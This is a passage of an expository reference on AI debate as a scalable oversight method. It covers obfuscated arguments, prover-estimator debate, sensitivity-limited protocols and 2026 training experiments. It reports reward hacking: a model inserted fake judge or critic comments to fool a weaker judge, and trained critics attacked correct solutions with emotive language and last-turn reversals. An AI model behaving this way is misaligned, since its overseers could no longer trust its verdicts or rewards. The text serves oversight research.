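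Experts also use concepts that compress an argument, and a judge can sometimes follow the argument without understanding the concepts. In an example from *AI safety via debate*, two debaters agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. One debater then denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that this debater is wrong. But people often reason with concepts that nobody has defined this precisely, and Irving and colleagues expected debates about those to be difficult. An argument may also depend on a method, as arguments from weak evidence depend on probability theory, and a debater might fail to convince the judge that the method is sound.

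AI models may have a larger gap between what they know and what they can show. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, considers the objection that some AI reasoning has no version that people could check. Human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, and computer scientists generally believe that any reasonable kind of computer can imitate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, which means the number of steps is raised to no more than some fixed power. So a checkable version should exist, but if the power is two, 10,000 steps of the model's reasoning become 100 million steps for people. The post also describes a model that has learned a quick rule from its entire training data. A checkable justification for that rule might be about as long as the data.

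The correct answers that a judge rejects under this rule are therefore disproportionately ones that a debater knows from experience or that depend on ideas the judge lacks. These are also the answers for which people most need a more knowledgeable system.

### What debaters with limited computing power can support

The length of an argument was supposed to matter little in AI debate, because a debate follows only one branch of the argument. Irving and colleagues' theorem covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Barnes and Christiano extended this to NEXP, the class of problems for which a correct "yes" has a proof that a computer could check, though the proof may be exponentially long. They let a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent, which makes it possible to test parts of an argument that nobody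 could write out in full.

A judge can settle a debate by reading very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculation made of simple logical operations, each with two inputs. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other points to one that is wrong. With about a million operations, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the operation the opponent chose, then three more for its two inputs and claimed result. Those 23 bits settle the debate, provided that the opponent pointed to the right operation.

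The PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called their theorem an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a model's internal concepts would let it work through an enormous argument by expanding only the parts in dispute. They later decided this was too optimistic, and that a judge can essentially trust only conclusions the honest debater has the resources to verify.

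In complexity theory terms, this limits the debaters to problems in MA. A problem is in MA if a correct "yes" has a proof of manageable length that a checker can verify quickly, possibly using random choices, with a small chance of error. Roughly, the debater must be able to write out the argument and check it. If the prime-counting game from the start of this reference used a range up to a 100-digit number, the debate would need only about 330 rounds. But to know which half of a false count to dispute, the opponent would have to count primes, which would take something like 10^50 steps with the best method that *AI safety via debate* cites.

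MA still includes many arguments too long for a judge to read. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) give a method in which the honest debater does only a feasible amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps college students learn. One debater writes out a complete review of the research, including a judgment on the quality of every study. The opponent can find any mistake in the review by going through the steps. The opponent points to one step and the judge checks only that step, so the judge's work doesn't grow with the length of the review.

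In that debate, the opponent's silence is good evidence, and the judge has no reason to reject the review just because it is long. A judge who rejects all long arguments would reject it anyway. The rule therefore loses answers that an ordinary debate would have settled correctly, as well as answers that debaters with limited computing power could never have supported.

Researchers disagree about how much the restriction to MA matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider problems with checkable solutions arguably the most important ones for safety, because they include cases where a model proposes a plan and argues that it will work. Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that the restriction may sound academic, but think it caused serious trouble in their experiments with people. When a reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, the reply was that this works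 if the arguments are short enough, and is close to how debate would probably run in practice.

### Whether one error ruins a long proof

The table above assumes that a mistake in any node makes the whole argument worthless. A recent project in mathematics provided an unusually thorough test of this assumption. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that mathematicians have a complete list of them fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to translate the proof into Lean in 24 days.

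Most of the errors they found were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing assumptions. They also had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published proof, about one for every 440 pages. A judge who expected serious errors at that rate, and thought any one of them would be fatal, would have given the theorem practically no chance of being true, even though it is true.

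The worst problem was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that the classification relies on. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion used in the 1986 proof. The theorem was true, and Axiom proved it another way. The rest of the classification uses only the theorem's statement, so the new proof could replace the old one.

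Smaller mistakes often do no damage because readers correct them without noticing. A separate team, mostly from Tsinghua University, had already formalized four important theorems from the same classification. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the team found wrong symbols and subscripts that people tend to skip over or fix as they read. A judge who checks steps literally would count each one as a failure.

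If most errors are repairable, the earlier arithmetic greatly underestimates how often a conclusion survives. Suppose a 30-node argument has a 4% chance of error at each node, but debaters could repair nine errors in ten without changing the conclusion. The chance that the conclusion survives is then 0.996^30, or 89%, compared with 29% when every error is fatal.

Nobody has measured that repair rate for debate arguments, and the classification probably gives too favorable an impression, because specialists had decades to find and fix its problems. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) recounts that the mathematician Daniel Gorenstein announced the classification complete in 1983, but one important gap remained until 2004, when mathematicians filled it with a 1,221-page proof. A debater could not make a repair of that size during a debate.

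Ordinary papers have had less scrutiny. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five papers, including one of his own, and the mistakes in all five were real. He notes that published mistakes range from a wrong constant to a theorem that is false as stated.

An argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one error that nobody can fix without giving up the conclusion, while the errors in an argument for a true conclusion may all be fixable. The judge should therefore let a debater try to fix a mistake before losing the debate over it. This keeps honest debaters from losing over misprints and bad wording, but it doesn't help the judge with an obfuscated argument.

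### What a model might learn from rejection

Verdicts serve as rewards, and debaters in the original proposal choose their own answers, so a rule against complex arguments could also change which answers a model gives. This is an inference from the incentives, not an experimental result. Suppose a model can find the correct answer to a question, but defending it takes a long argument, while a simpler incorrect answer would win one debate in ten. If the judge rejects every long argument, the model wins more often with the incorrect answer. It might learn, for example, to blame a pump's failure on one worn bearing even when it had good evidence that several small faults had combined to cause it.

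Developers could easily miss this. In the example of 100 answers, 50 of the 70 correct answers have simple arguments, so a model that preferred easily defended answers would still be right most of the time. It would do especially well on questions that people can audit, since those tend to have short arguments. Developers may also use the model's opening answers without holding a debate, so nobody would see the longer argument that the model had learned to avoid.

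One way to weaken this incentive is to reward a debater for admitting that the debate can't settle the question. Irving and colleagues propose this if the debater successfully argues that ignorance is justified. Their example is a 100-move debate about who would win a long game. Alice says that the game will last too long to tell. The debaters then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob hasn't won after 100 moves, Alice has made her case.

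An honest debater with a long argument could use this option too. In the pump example, admitting ignorance would have to earn more than a tenth of the reward for a win, or the model would still blame the bearing. If the reward for admitting ignorance is too high, debaters will admit ignorance about everything. Developers would notice that, but Irving and colleagues point out that the opposite failure is harder to see, because the opponent might be unable to show that a debater who answered confidently should have admitted ignorance.

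### When the loss is acceptable

A designer may reasonably accept these losses when a false acceptance is much worse than a false rejection. Irving and colleagues make a similar judgment about questions too hard for human judges: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." They add that people may not want answers that nobody can explain, even from a more capable model. If the delay is tolerable, waiting until debate can produce equally capable models would still bring most of the benefit.

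In the example of 100 answers, rejecting every complex argument is worthwhile at the first audit if a false acceptance is more than twice as bad as a false rejection, which is plausible for a decision about safety. Once the dishonest debaters have adapted, it is worthwhile even if a false acceptance is somewhat less bad than a false rejection.

Irving and colleagues worry that developers are less likely to use debate if it produces weaker models than other kinds of training. A judge who rejects every complicated argument would add to any such disadvantage.

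The defense also assumes that rejecting an argument is cautious. That is true when a long argument says that a new valve is safe, because the plant can keep its old one. But suppose the valve is already in use and an honest debater offers a 400-step calculation to show that it will burst. If the judge rejects the calculation for its length and rules for the opponent, it wrongly accepts the claim that the valve is safe, and the plant keeps running with a dangerous valve.

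A designer can deal with this by making the rule depend on what happens after the verdict. A judge might not approve a valve because of a long unrefuted argument that it is safe, but might order a test after an equally long unrefuted argument that it is dangerous. Dishonest debaters would then have a reason to write long false warnings, but an unnecessary test usually does much less harm than a burst valve.

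## Rejecting fragile arguments instead of complex ones

Rules about complexity group together arguments that may have little in common except their size. Suppose one case for a valve's safety rests on 400 separate test reports, and another on a 400-step calculation. If ten of the reports are wrong, the other 390 still support the conclusion, but a single wrong step in the calculation may make its result worthless. Random checks are therefore a good test of the reports but a poor test of the calculation.

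The calculation is a fragile argument, meaning that errors in very few subclaims can overturn its conclusion. Since 2025, theorists have designed debates that give no credit to fragile arguments, whatever their length. An opponent can show from an argument's structure that it is fragile, without finding an error or having any record of how similar arguments turned out.

### Prover-estimator debate

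In the physics debates, the opponent had to choose a subclaim to attack, and an obfuscated argument left it guessing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the opponent an easier job. In prover-estimator debate, one debater (the prover) makes the argument, and the other (the estimator) only says how likely each part of it is to be true. The prover then has to find fault with those numbers. A debate goes as follows:

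1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims. The estimator gives each one a probability, which may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim.
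4. The debaters repeat the last two steps until they reach a leaf, which the judge decides.

After each division of a claim into subclaims, the judge compares the probability that the subclaims imply for the claim with the one the estimator gave it before. Suppose the estimator gave a claim 10%, then gave its subclaims probabilities that together imply 90% for the claim. A prover that said 10% was too low earns a reward proportional to the gap, and one that said it was too high loses the same amount. At a leaf, the judge's decision replaces the new probabilities. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also gets a small opening payment if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability. When both debaters are honest, this payment is all the prover earns.

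In the RSA-2048 debate, the dishonest prover claims that the number has no prime factor up to its square root, and splits that range at X. The estimator has run a primality test showing that the number is composite, so it gives the claim a 0% chance. It then gives a 50% chance that there is no factor below X, and says that exactly one of the two ranges contains a factor. These answers also imply 0% for the whole claim, so they are consistent with its first estimate. If the prover picks the lower range, it has to say whether 50% is too high or too low, but it doesn't know where the factor is. Its gains and losses therefore cancel out on average, as they do each time it halves the range again, and the estimator wins without finding the factor.

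An estimator might also lie about a true claim by giving it a probability of 10%. An honest prover then divides the claim into subclaims that it knows to be true. If the estimator gives them all high probabilities, it contradicts its own 10%. If it gives one of them a low probability, the prover moves the debate to that subclaim, and the estimator faces the same choice. When the debate reaches a leaf, the judge decides it.

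### Why the prover needs a stable argument

A lying estimator can escape this if the argument is fragile. Suppose a true claim depends on all of 100 true subclaims. The estimator can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each subclaim a 99% probability, which is one percentage point too low, but gives the whole claim a 0% probability, which is 100 points too low. The prover can attack only one subclaim at a time, so it can dispute only a one-point error.

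Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) suggest treating the subclaims as pieces of evidence. An estimator who assigns each piece a probability of 90% should assign the main claim about 95%, so errors shrink between the subclaims and the main claim. The proofs use a looser version of the condition, which allows errors to grow by at most a factor of ρ at each level.

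If ρ is 4 and the estimator is wrong by 80 points about a claim, it must be wrong by at least 20 points about one of the subclaims, at least 5 points one level down, and at least 1.25 points below that. The rewards grow fourfold each round to compensate. In a debate with three divisions, a 1.25-point error at the leaf therefore counts as much as an 80-point error at the start, so the estimator can't reduce the penalty for a lie by spreading it across subclaims.

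Without a stable argument, an honest prover may fail to earn a reward for a correct answer. A dishonest prover gains nothing from an unstable argument, because a suitable estimator can avoid losing to any argument, stable or not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety, where safety means only that training doesn't reward incorrect answers. Losing a correct answer can also be dangerous, for example when it is a warning about a valve already in use.

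The safety guarantee also has conditions. One way to make an argument stable is to support each leaf with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. The protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent, and the vote can be wrong if it isn't. Three pressure tests with the same faulty gauge might all indicate that a dangerous valve is safe. Irving added, in a comment under the post, that the estimator must know what the prover knows. If the prover is a much stronger model, it may be able to steer through its argument in ways the estimator can't defend against.

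Barnes admired the formal work but wrote in another comment that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, which is roughly what a judge using base rates does. Barnes and Christiano had wanted a way to identify honest arguments that a judge can trust, and Barnes did not think the new protocol solved their original examples.

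### A failed attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. Both debaters started from a one-billion-parameter Llama model, very small by current standards. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with passages of several thousand words. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the leaves by majority vote over several checks. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates to make its probabilities match the larger models' verdicts, and updated the prover every fifth batch by reinforcement learning.

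Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the untrained model. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

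Guan and Hou call the failure structural, a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. A simpler explanation, that the models were too weak to do the task, fits their results at least as well, and they list model size among their limitations. They also kept the debates shallow and planted no hidden flaws, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about obfuscation. They don't regard it as a refutation of the protocol.

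A gap remains between the theory and training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that would build one, but they point out that nobody can run it, because each step requires the true answers to the questions under debate. The size of the estimator in the proof also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each division. The relevant factor is about a million with ten subclaims and about a trillion with twenty.

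### Letting the opponent object to fragility

In 2026 Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of questions that requires less of the opponent. The debaters and the judge first agree on a rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote. The defender of an answer divides it into subclaims and says which of them are true. The opponent then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in those statements. If the sensitivity is above a preset limit, the defender loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent draws a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the defender has to support it in the same way. After a fixed number of divisions, the judge decides whether the last subclaim drawn is true, and the defender wins if that decision matches what the defender said.

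In their example, the judge will accept a statistical assumption if most of the correct, published papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 600 papers and the defender claims that 400 of them are correct and support the assumption. If there is no majority, at most 300 meet both conditions, so at least 100 of the 400 claims are false. An opponent who picks one of the 400 at random has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one. The sensitivity here is 4.

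Now suppose there are 99 papers and the defender claims that 50 support the assumption. A single false claim would change the majority, so the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, and the sensitivity is 50. If all 99 papers had to support the assumption, the sensitivity would be 99. Li and colleagues think it reasonable for the defender to lose in such cases, because an argument that needs so many fuzzy human judgments to all be right deserves suspicion anyway.

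The judge also has to be satisfied with the rule for combining subclaims. A defender can't make the valve calculation robust by calling it a vote among 400 steps, because a calculation with most of its steps right can still give the wrong answer.

### Fractional block sensitivity

The quantity that the opponent calculates is called fractional block sensitivity. Take the defender's statements about the subclaims, and call a set of subclaims critical if reversing the defender's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Give each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. Then

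ρ = the smallest possible total of all the weights

and the opponent picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

When 400 of 600 papers form the majority, at least 100 of their 400 statements must change to remove it. Giving each statement a weight of 1/100 is enough, so the total weight ρ is 4. If the conclusion also depends on a background assumption, that assumption is critical on its own and needs a weight of 1, which raises ρ to 5. The opponent should examine the assumption with probability 1/5, which is then the chance of catching an error there, and otherwise examine one of the 400 papers at random. If the majority is false, at least a quarter of the 400 statements are false, so the opponent finds a false one with probability at least 4/5 × 1/4 = 1/5.

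The proof of the general result is short. If the defender's conclusion is wrong, the subclaims that the defender got wrong must form a critical set, because correcting them all would give the right conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so the opponent picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The opponent doesn't need to know or even suspect which subclaims are false.

These weights come from query complexity, which studies how many parts of an input an algorithm must read. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013) describes a checker that reads each part with a probability equal to its weight. In the example with the background assumption, this checker would read five subclaims on average and catch a false conclusion at least 63% of the time.

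A debate follows only one subclaim at each level. If the defender's answer is wrong and there are *d* levels, the opponent has at least a 1/ρ chance of staying on a false claim at every level, so

P(the defender loses) ≥ ρ^−d

With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, this is 1/64. A defender with a wrong answer could win 63 of every 64 debates, so one debate is weak evidence. In 200 independent runs, the chance of catching the defender at least once is

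1 − (63/64)^200 ≈ 96%

If every claim has 600 subclaims, the full argument has 216 million leaves, and the judge has decided at most 200 of them. The table gives the corresponding numbers for other rules, assuming the argument has the same form at all three levels.

| What the defender claims | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a wrong answer per run | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 600 subclaims are true, and a majority is enough | 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
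| The same, plus one necessary assumption | 5 | 1 in 125 | 373 |
| 50 of 99 subclaims are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| All 99 subclaims are true, and all are necessary | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

A designer has to limit the number of levels as well as ρ. In the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano built from unrelated statements, each claim needs two subclaims to be true, so the sensitivity is only 2, well within a limit of 4. But after ten levels, the chance of finding the one false leaf is 1 in 1,024, no better than guessing.

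The calculation also assumes that an honest defender never loses a leaf. The protocol requires the defender to be right about every subclaim, including ones that don't affect the conclusion, and the judge to be right about every leaf. If the judge wrongly faults 1% of true leaves, an honest defender will lose at least one of 200 runs 87% of the time. The designer would therefore have to compare how often defenders lose, rather than reject an answer after one loss. An honest defender would lose 1% of runs and a dishonest one at least 2.5%, and it takes roughly 750 runs to tell those rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way.

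Li and colleagues give a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate does. Their opponent can use the same sampling method against every defender, whereas the estimator's right strategy in prover-estimator debate depends on the particular prover. Their method also works on each individual question, while the results for prover-estimator debate hold on average over many questions. Li and colleagues expect their kind of guarantee to make training more stable, but they report no training experiments.

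### How much better another protocol could do

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same arguments, if the only way to learn whether a leaf is true is to ask the judge. They consider a checker that can see the whole argument, has an honest opponent's help, and chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. If every division has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the checker asks about *m* leaves, then

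difference in acceptance rates ≤ m × ρ^−d

The difference is between how often the checker accepts the argument when its leaves are as claimed and how often it accepts when some are false and the conclusion is wrong. The bound applies to the set of false leaves that is hardest for that checker to detect.

To see why, suppose someone knows how likely the checker is to ask about each leaf. These probabilities add up to at most *m*. A fragile argument has many different critical sets, so in at least one of them the probabilities add up to no more than *m*/ρ^d. If only the leaves in that set are false, the checker sees the same answers as for a sound argument unless it asks about one of them.

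With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, a checker that is wrong no more than 5% of the time in either case needs at least 58 questions. The 200 runs in the earlier example are within a small factor of that. With 50 of 99 papers at each level, the minimum is 112,500 questions. In the simplest case, the earlier spot-check example, an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and 50 checks give a difference of at most 5%, however the judge chooses them.

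Chen and colleagues cite a similar limit for protocols with only one debater. If a conclusion depends on every one of many unpredictable answers, the judge has to check them all. But they also show that a single debater is enough when the conclusion would survive a small share of wrong answers. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, the guarantee comes from random sampling, so it doesn't require an opponent who understands the subject. An opponent who recognizes a false subclaim can still improve on that guarantee by going straight to it.

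The limit depends on two conditions. The leaves must be different questions, since otherwise a single answer would settle many of them. The judge must also be a black box, meaning that nobody can learn the judge's answers without asking. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that this second condition could be removed completely for human judgment, though relaxing it partly might allow better protocols.

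### What is left for base rates

Repeated debates can overcome an unfavorable base rate when the argument is robust. Suppose only 5% of answers of some kind are correct, and an answer survives 200 runs with ρ = 4 and *d* = 3. A wrong answer would survive about 4% of the time, so the probability that this one is correct rises from 5% to 55%. After 500 runs without a loss, it would be above 99%. A judge who rejected the argument because of the 5% base rate would have rejected a correct answer that the debate could have confirmed.

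Debate provides almost no evidence for a fragile argument. If all 99 subclaims are necessary at each of three levels, surviving 200 runs raises the probability from 5% to 5.001%. A judge may still have good reason to favor one answer, just as most complexity theorists believe that P and NP are different, but that confidence comes from the prior. More debate of the same kind won't help unless someone finds a more robust argument or a way to check the fragile one.

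A base rate could still help if it showed where errors tend to be. The referees of AI-written proofs found that the models passed too quickly over the hardest steps, and a judge who concentrated on those steps might find errors faster than the limit suggests. The theorem would still hold, because it concerns the arrangement of errors that is hardest for a given checker to detect. But dishonest debaters in training would have a reason to move their errors towards that arrangement.

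A fragility rule also needs a verdict for cases where both answers have only fragile arguments. Under the protocol, a defender with a fragile argument loses even then.

### Honest arguments that stay out

Barnes pointed out that the stability condition in prover-estimator debate excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. The looser limit on sensitivity allows some of these arguments. With a limit of 4 and three levels, an argument can have up to 64 leaves that are all necessary. Some of the honest arguments from the physics debates might fit within that limit. A 400-step calculation would not, unless a machine could check it or the defender could support the result in other ways.

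Claims that nothing is wrong are especially hard to defend. The claim that a particular weld will fail has a sensitivity of 1, because the judge only needs to look at that weld, while the claim that all 400 welds will hold has a sensitivity of 400. An engineer can make the argument for safety less fragile by building in a margin, so that the structure survives a few bad welds. If the structure has no such margin, even an honest argument that it is safe may be fragile.

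The rule rejects close calls for the same reason, which gives defenders an incentive to exaggerate the margin. Suppose exactly 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion. A defender who says so loses immediately. If the defender claims 66, the sensitivity falls below 4 and the argument passes. In a debate with one level, a randomly chosen paper exposes the lie only 24% of the time, so training on single debates would reward the exaggeration. Running many debates on each question and rejecting the answer if the defender loses any of them would remove that reward, at least with a judge who rarely makes mistakes. Letting the defender say that the evidence is too close to call would also help.

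Mathematical proofs remain a problem even when the debaters understand them well. In the RSA-2048 debate, the honest proof that the primality test works and the dishonest proof that there are no factors both depend on every step. A sensitivity limit treats them alike if they are similar in length when written out, even though a mistake in the primality proof would be much easier to find than a factor. Barnes would like a protocol that could detect this difference and accept large, fragile arguments when the debaters would have found any flaw, but nobody has one yet.

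Nobody knows how many useful questions have robust arguments either. Barnes thought the honest side in the physics debates might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence, and that counterexamples might be fairly rare. One counterexample is translation by a model that has learned a language without any translated examples. The model may translate correctly but have no compact argument that its translation is right. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind the safety case sketch, suggested studying debates about whether a textbook proof uses a particular theorem, with a judge who cannot see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what mathematicians find natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

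## Testing a judge that rejects unchecked arguments

None of the recent experiments on AI debate tests base-rate rejection directly, by giving a judge a measured base rate and telling it to reject unchecked arguments accordingly, and there may be no published experiment that does. But judges in several 2026 experiments leaned towards rejection for other reasons, and the results suggest what a designer should measure.

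### Critics who push the judge towards rejection

In training runs published in July 2026, two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model debated competition mathematics problems. One copy, the proposer, wrote a solution, and the other, the critic, attacked it. In a longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic made the final argument. The judge, a much weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model, decided whether the solution was valid, and its verdicts were the training reward. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

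The proposer's solutions improved throughout training, more than when the model trained on the judge's verdicts with no critic but less than when it trained on the correct answers.

Meanwhile, the judge got worse, and after about 50 steps of training in the longer version it began to reject far more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. Sometimes it described the solution as apparently correct at first, then called it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. When the researchers used the Qwen model itself as the judge, its verdicts were nearly perfect at the start, but it also began to reject more correct solutions, though more slowly.

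The proposer could probably keep learning from such a harsh judge because training compared eight solutions to the same problem and rewarded each one relative to their average, which cancels out a general tendency to reject. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. If four of the eight are correct, the average reward is 0.125, so a correct solution scores 0.075 above average and an incorrect one 0.075 below. A lenient judge that accepted 95% of correct solutions and 80% of incorrect ones would produce the same differences.

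The effect of a rule against complex arguments would not cancel out this way, because it would be larger for some solutions than for others, as in the example of the pump with several small faults. The July runs provide little evidence about such cases because competition problems usually have fairly short solutions. The researchers also reported results from only one random seed and described them as preliminary.

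In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues reported a larger Google DeepMind experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on harder competition problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. It voted eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic received the rest.

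Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. For example, it inserted comments that pretended to come from the judge, or from a critic who wasn't there. By 30% of the way through training, it was doing this in about 90% of its solutions. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed near it. The peaks were 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

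(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Accuracy rose by only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy didn't fall afterwards, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. They also warn that they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes their statistics look more certain than they are.

Debate worked only when the critic had a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that accuracy collapsed without the limit, but that the limit may stop a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. A rule that makes the judge distrust long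 arguments should therefore apply to the critic's arguments too.

One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but after training it attacked them just as a critic with adversarial instructions did. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, because after training they use only the proposer's first answer. They describe the method as conservative because the proposer must give an overwhelmingly convincing solution. An honest debater may be unable to do that if a correct answer can be supported only with a long argument.

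In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained critics using the correct answers. One critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but another, rewarded for persuading the judge of the right verdict, improved only slowly. Barnes had the same difficulty in the debate about water pipes, knowing that an argument was wrong without being able to show it. In Kenton's experiment, though, the critic may have improved slowly because the judge was inconsistent or slow to change its verdict.

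A designer might leave the critic untrained to avoid harsh attacks, but the evidence that an untrained critic helps is mixed. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training by sampling 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each solution, then giving more weight to the solutions and critiques that did best with the judge. In general, adding a critic made the selected solutions more accurate, but using the most persuasive critiques had almost no further effect. At Google DeepMind, early runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without a critic, and neither did early runs that permitted draws. The result for draws is a reason for some caution about letting the judge leave hard questions open.

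### Why both kinds of verdict need a score

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) points out that the debate experiments of 2023 and 2024 measured how debate affected the judge's accuracy. Accuracy would be a poor measure of base-rate rejection. If only 5% of the answers in a test are correct, a judge who rejects every answer without reading it is 95% accurate.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoided this problem by calculating separate F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, then averaging the two. The F1 score for a group is high only if the judge identifies most of the answers in that group and is usually right when it assigns an answer to it. Their follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, gives the example of a judge that accepts every answer when 60.8% are correct. Its accuracy is 60.8%, but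 its average F1 is 0.378 because it scores zero on the incorrect answers.

A reader objected that this average favors judges who give a balanced mix of verdicts, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues responded by also calculating a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of correct answers accepted + share of incorrect answers rejected − 1

One measure gives a score of zero, on average, to a judge who accepts everything, rejects everything or flips a coin. The main benefits of debate remained under this measure. It would also suit a test of judges who use base rates to reject arguments they cannot check.

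Elasky and colleagues paired five strong models with weaker judges, on programming problems or on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. They compared debates with a format in which the proposer defended its answer alone. In the debates, the critic could agree with the proposer's answer. The models were not trained for the debate. The table gives each kind of mistake as a share of all verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | False acceptances, no critic | False acceptances, with critic | False rejections, no critic | False rejections, with critic |
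|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 18.3% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 27.7% | 18.5% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 16.0% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 13.5% | 13.5% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 13.3% | 14.9% | 10.3% | 7.5% |

In the first three pairs, the critic cut false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points without causing more false rejections. It gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that would make a program fail. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge often summarized the critic's objections instead of checking them.

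A critic can also correct a judge that is too skeptical. Opus 4.5 could solve only 29% of the puzzles itself. When it saw only the proposed answer, it rejected about a third of the correct answers (21.0% of all verdicts). When it also saw the critic's opinion, false rejections fell to 0.8% of verdicts, while false acceptances rose from 16.0% to 19.2%. A critic that is rewarded only when the judge rejects an answer would have no incentive to give this help.

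However, the judges may have been following the critic more than checking it. For the larger Qwen pair, Elasky and colleagues report that the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The critic presumably made more mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the difference, but the researchers suspect that the judge was largely agreeing with the critic without checking its arguments.

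### A skeptical prompt and a few fact checks

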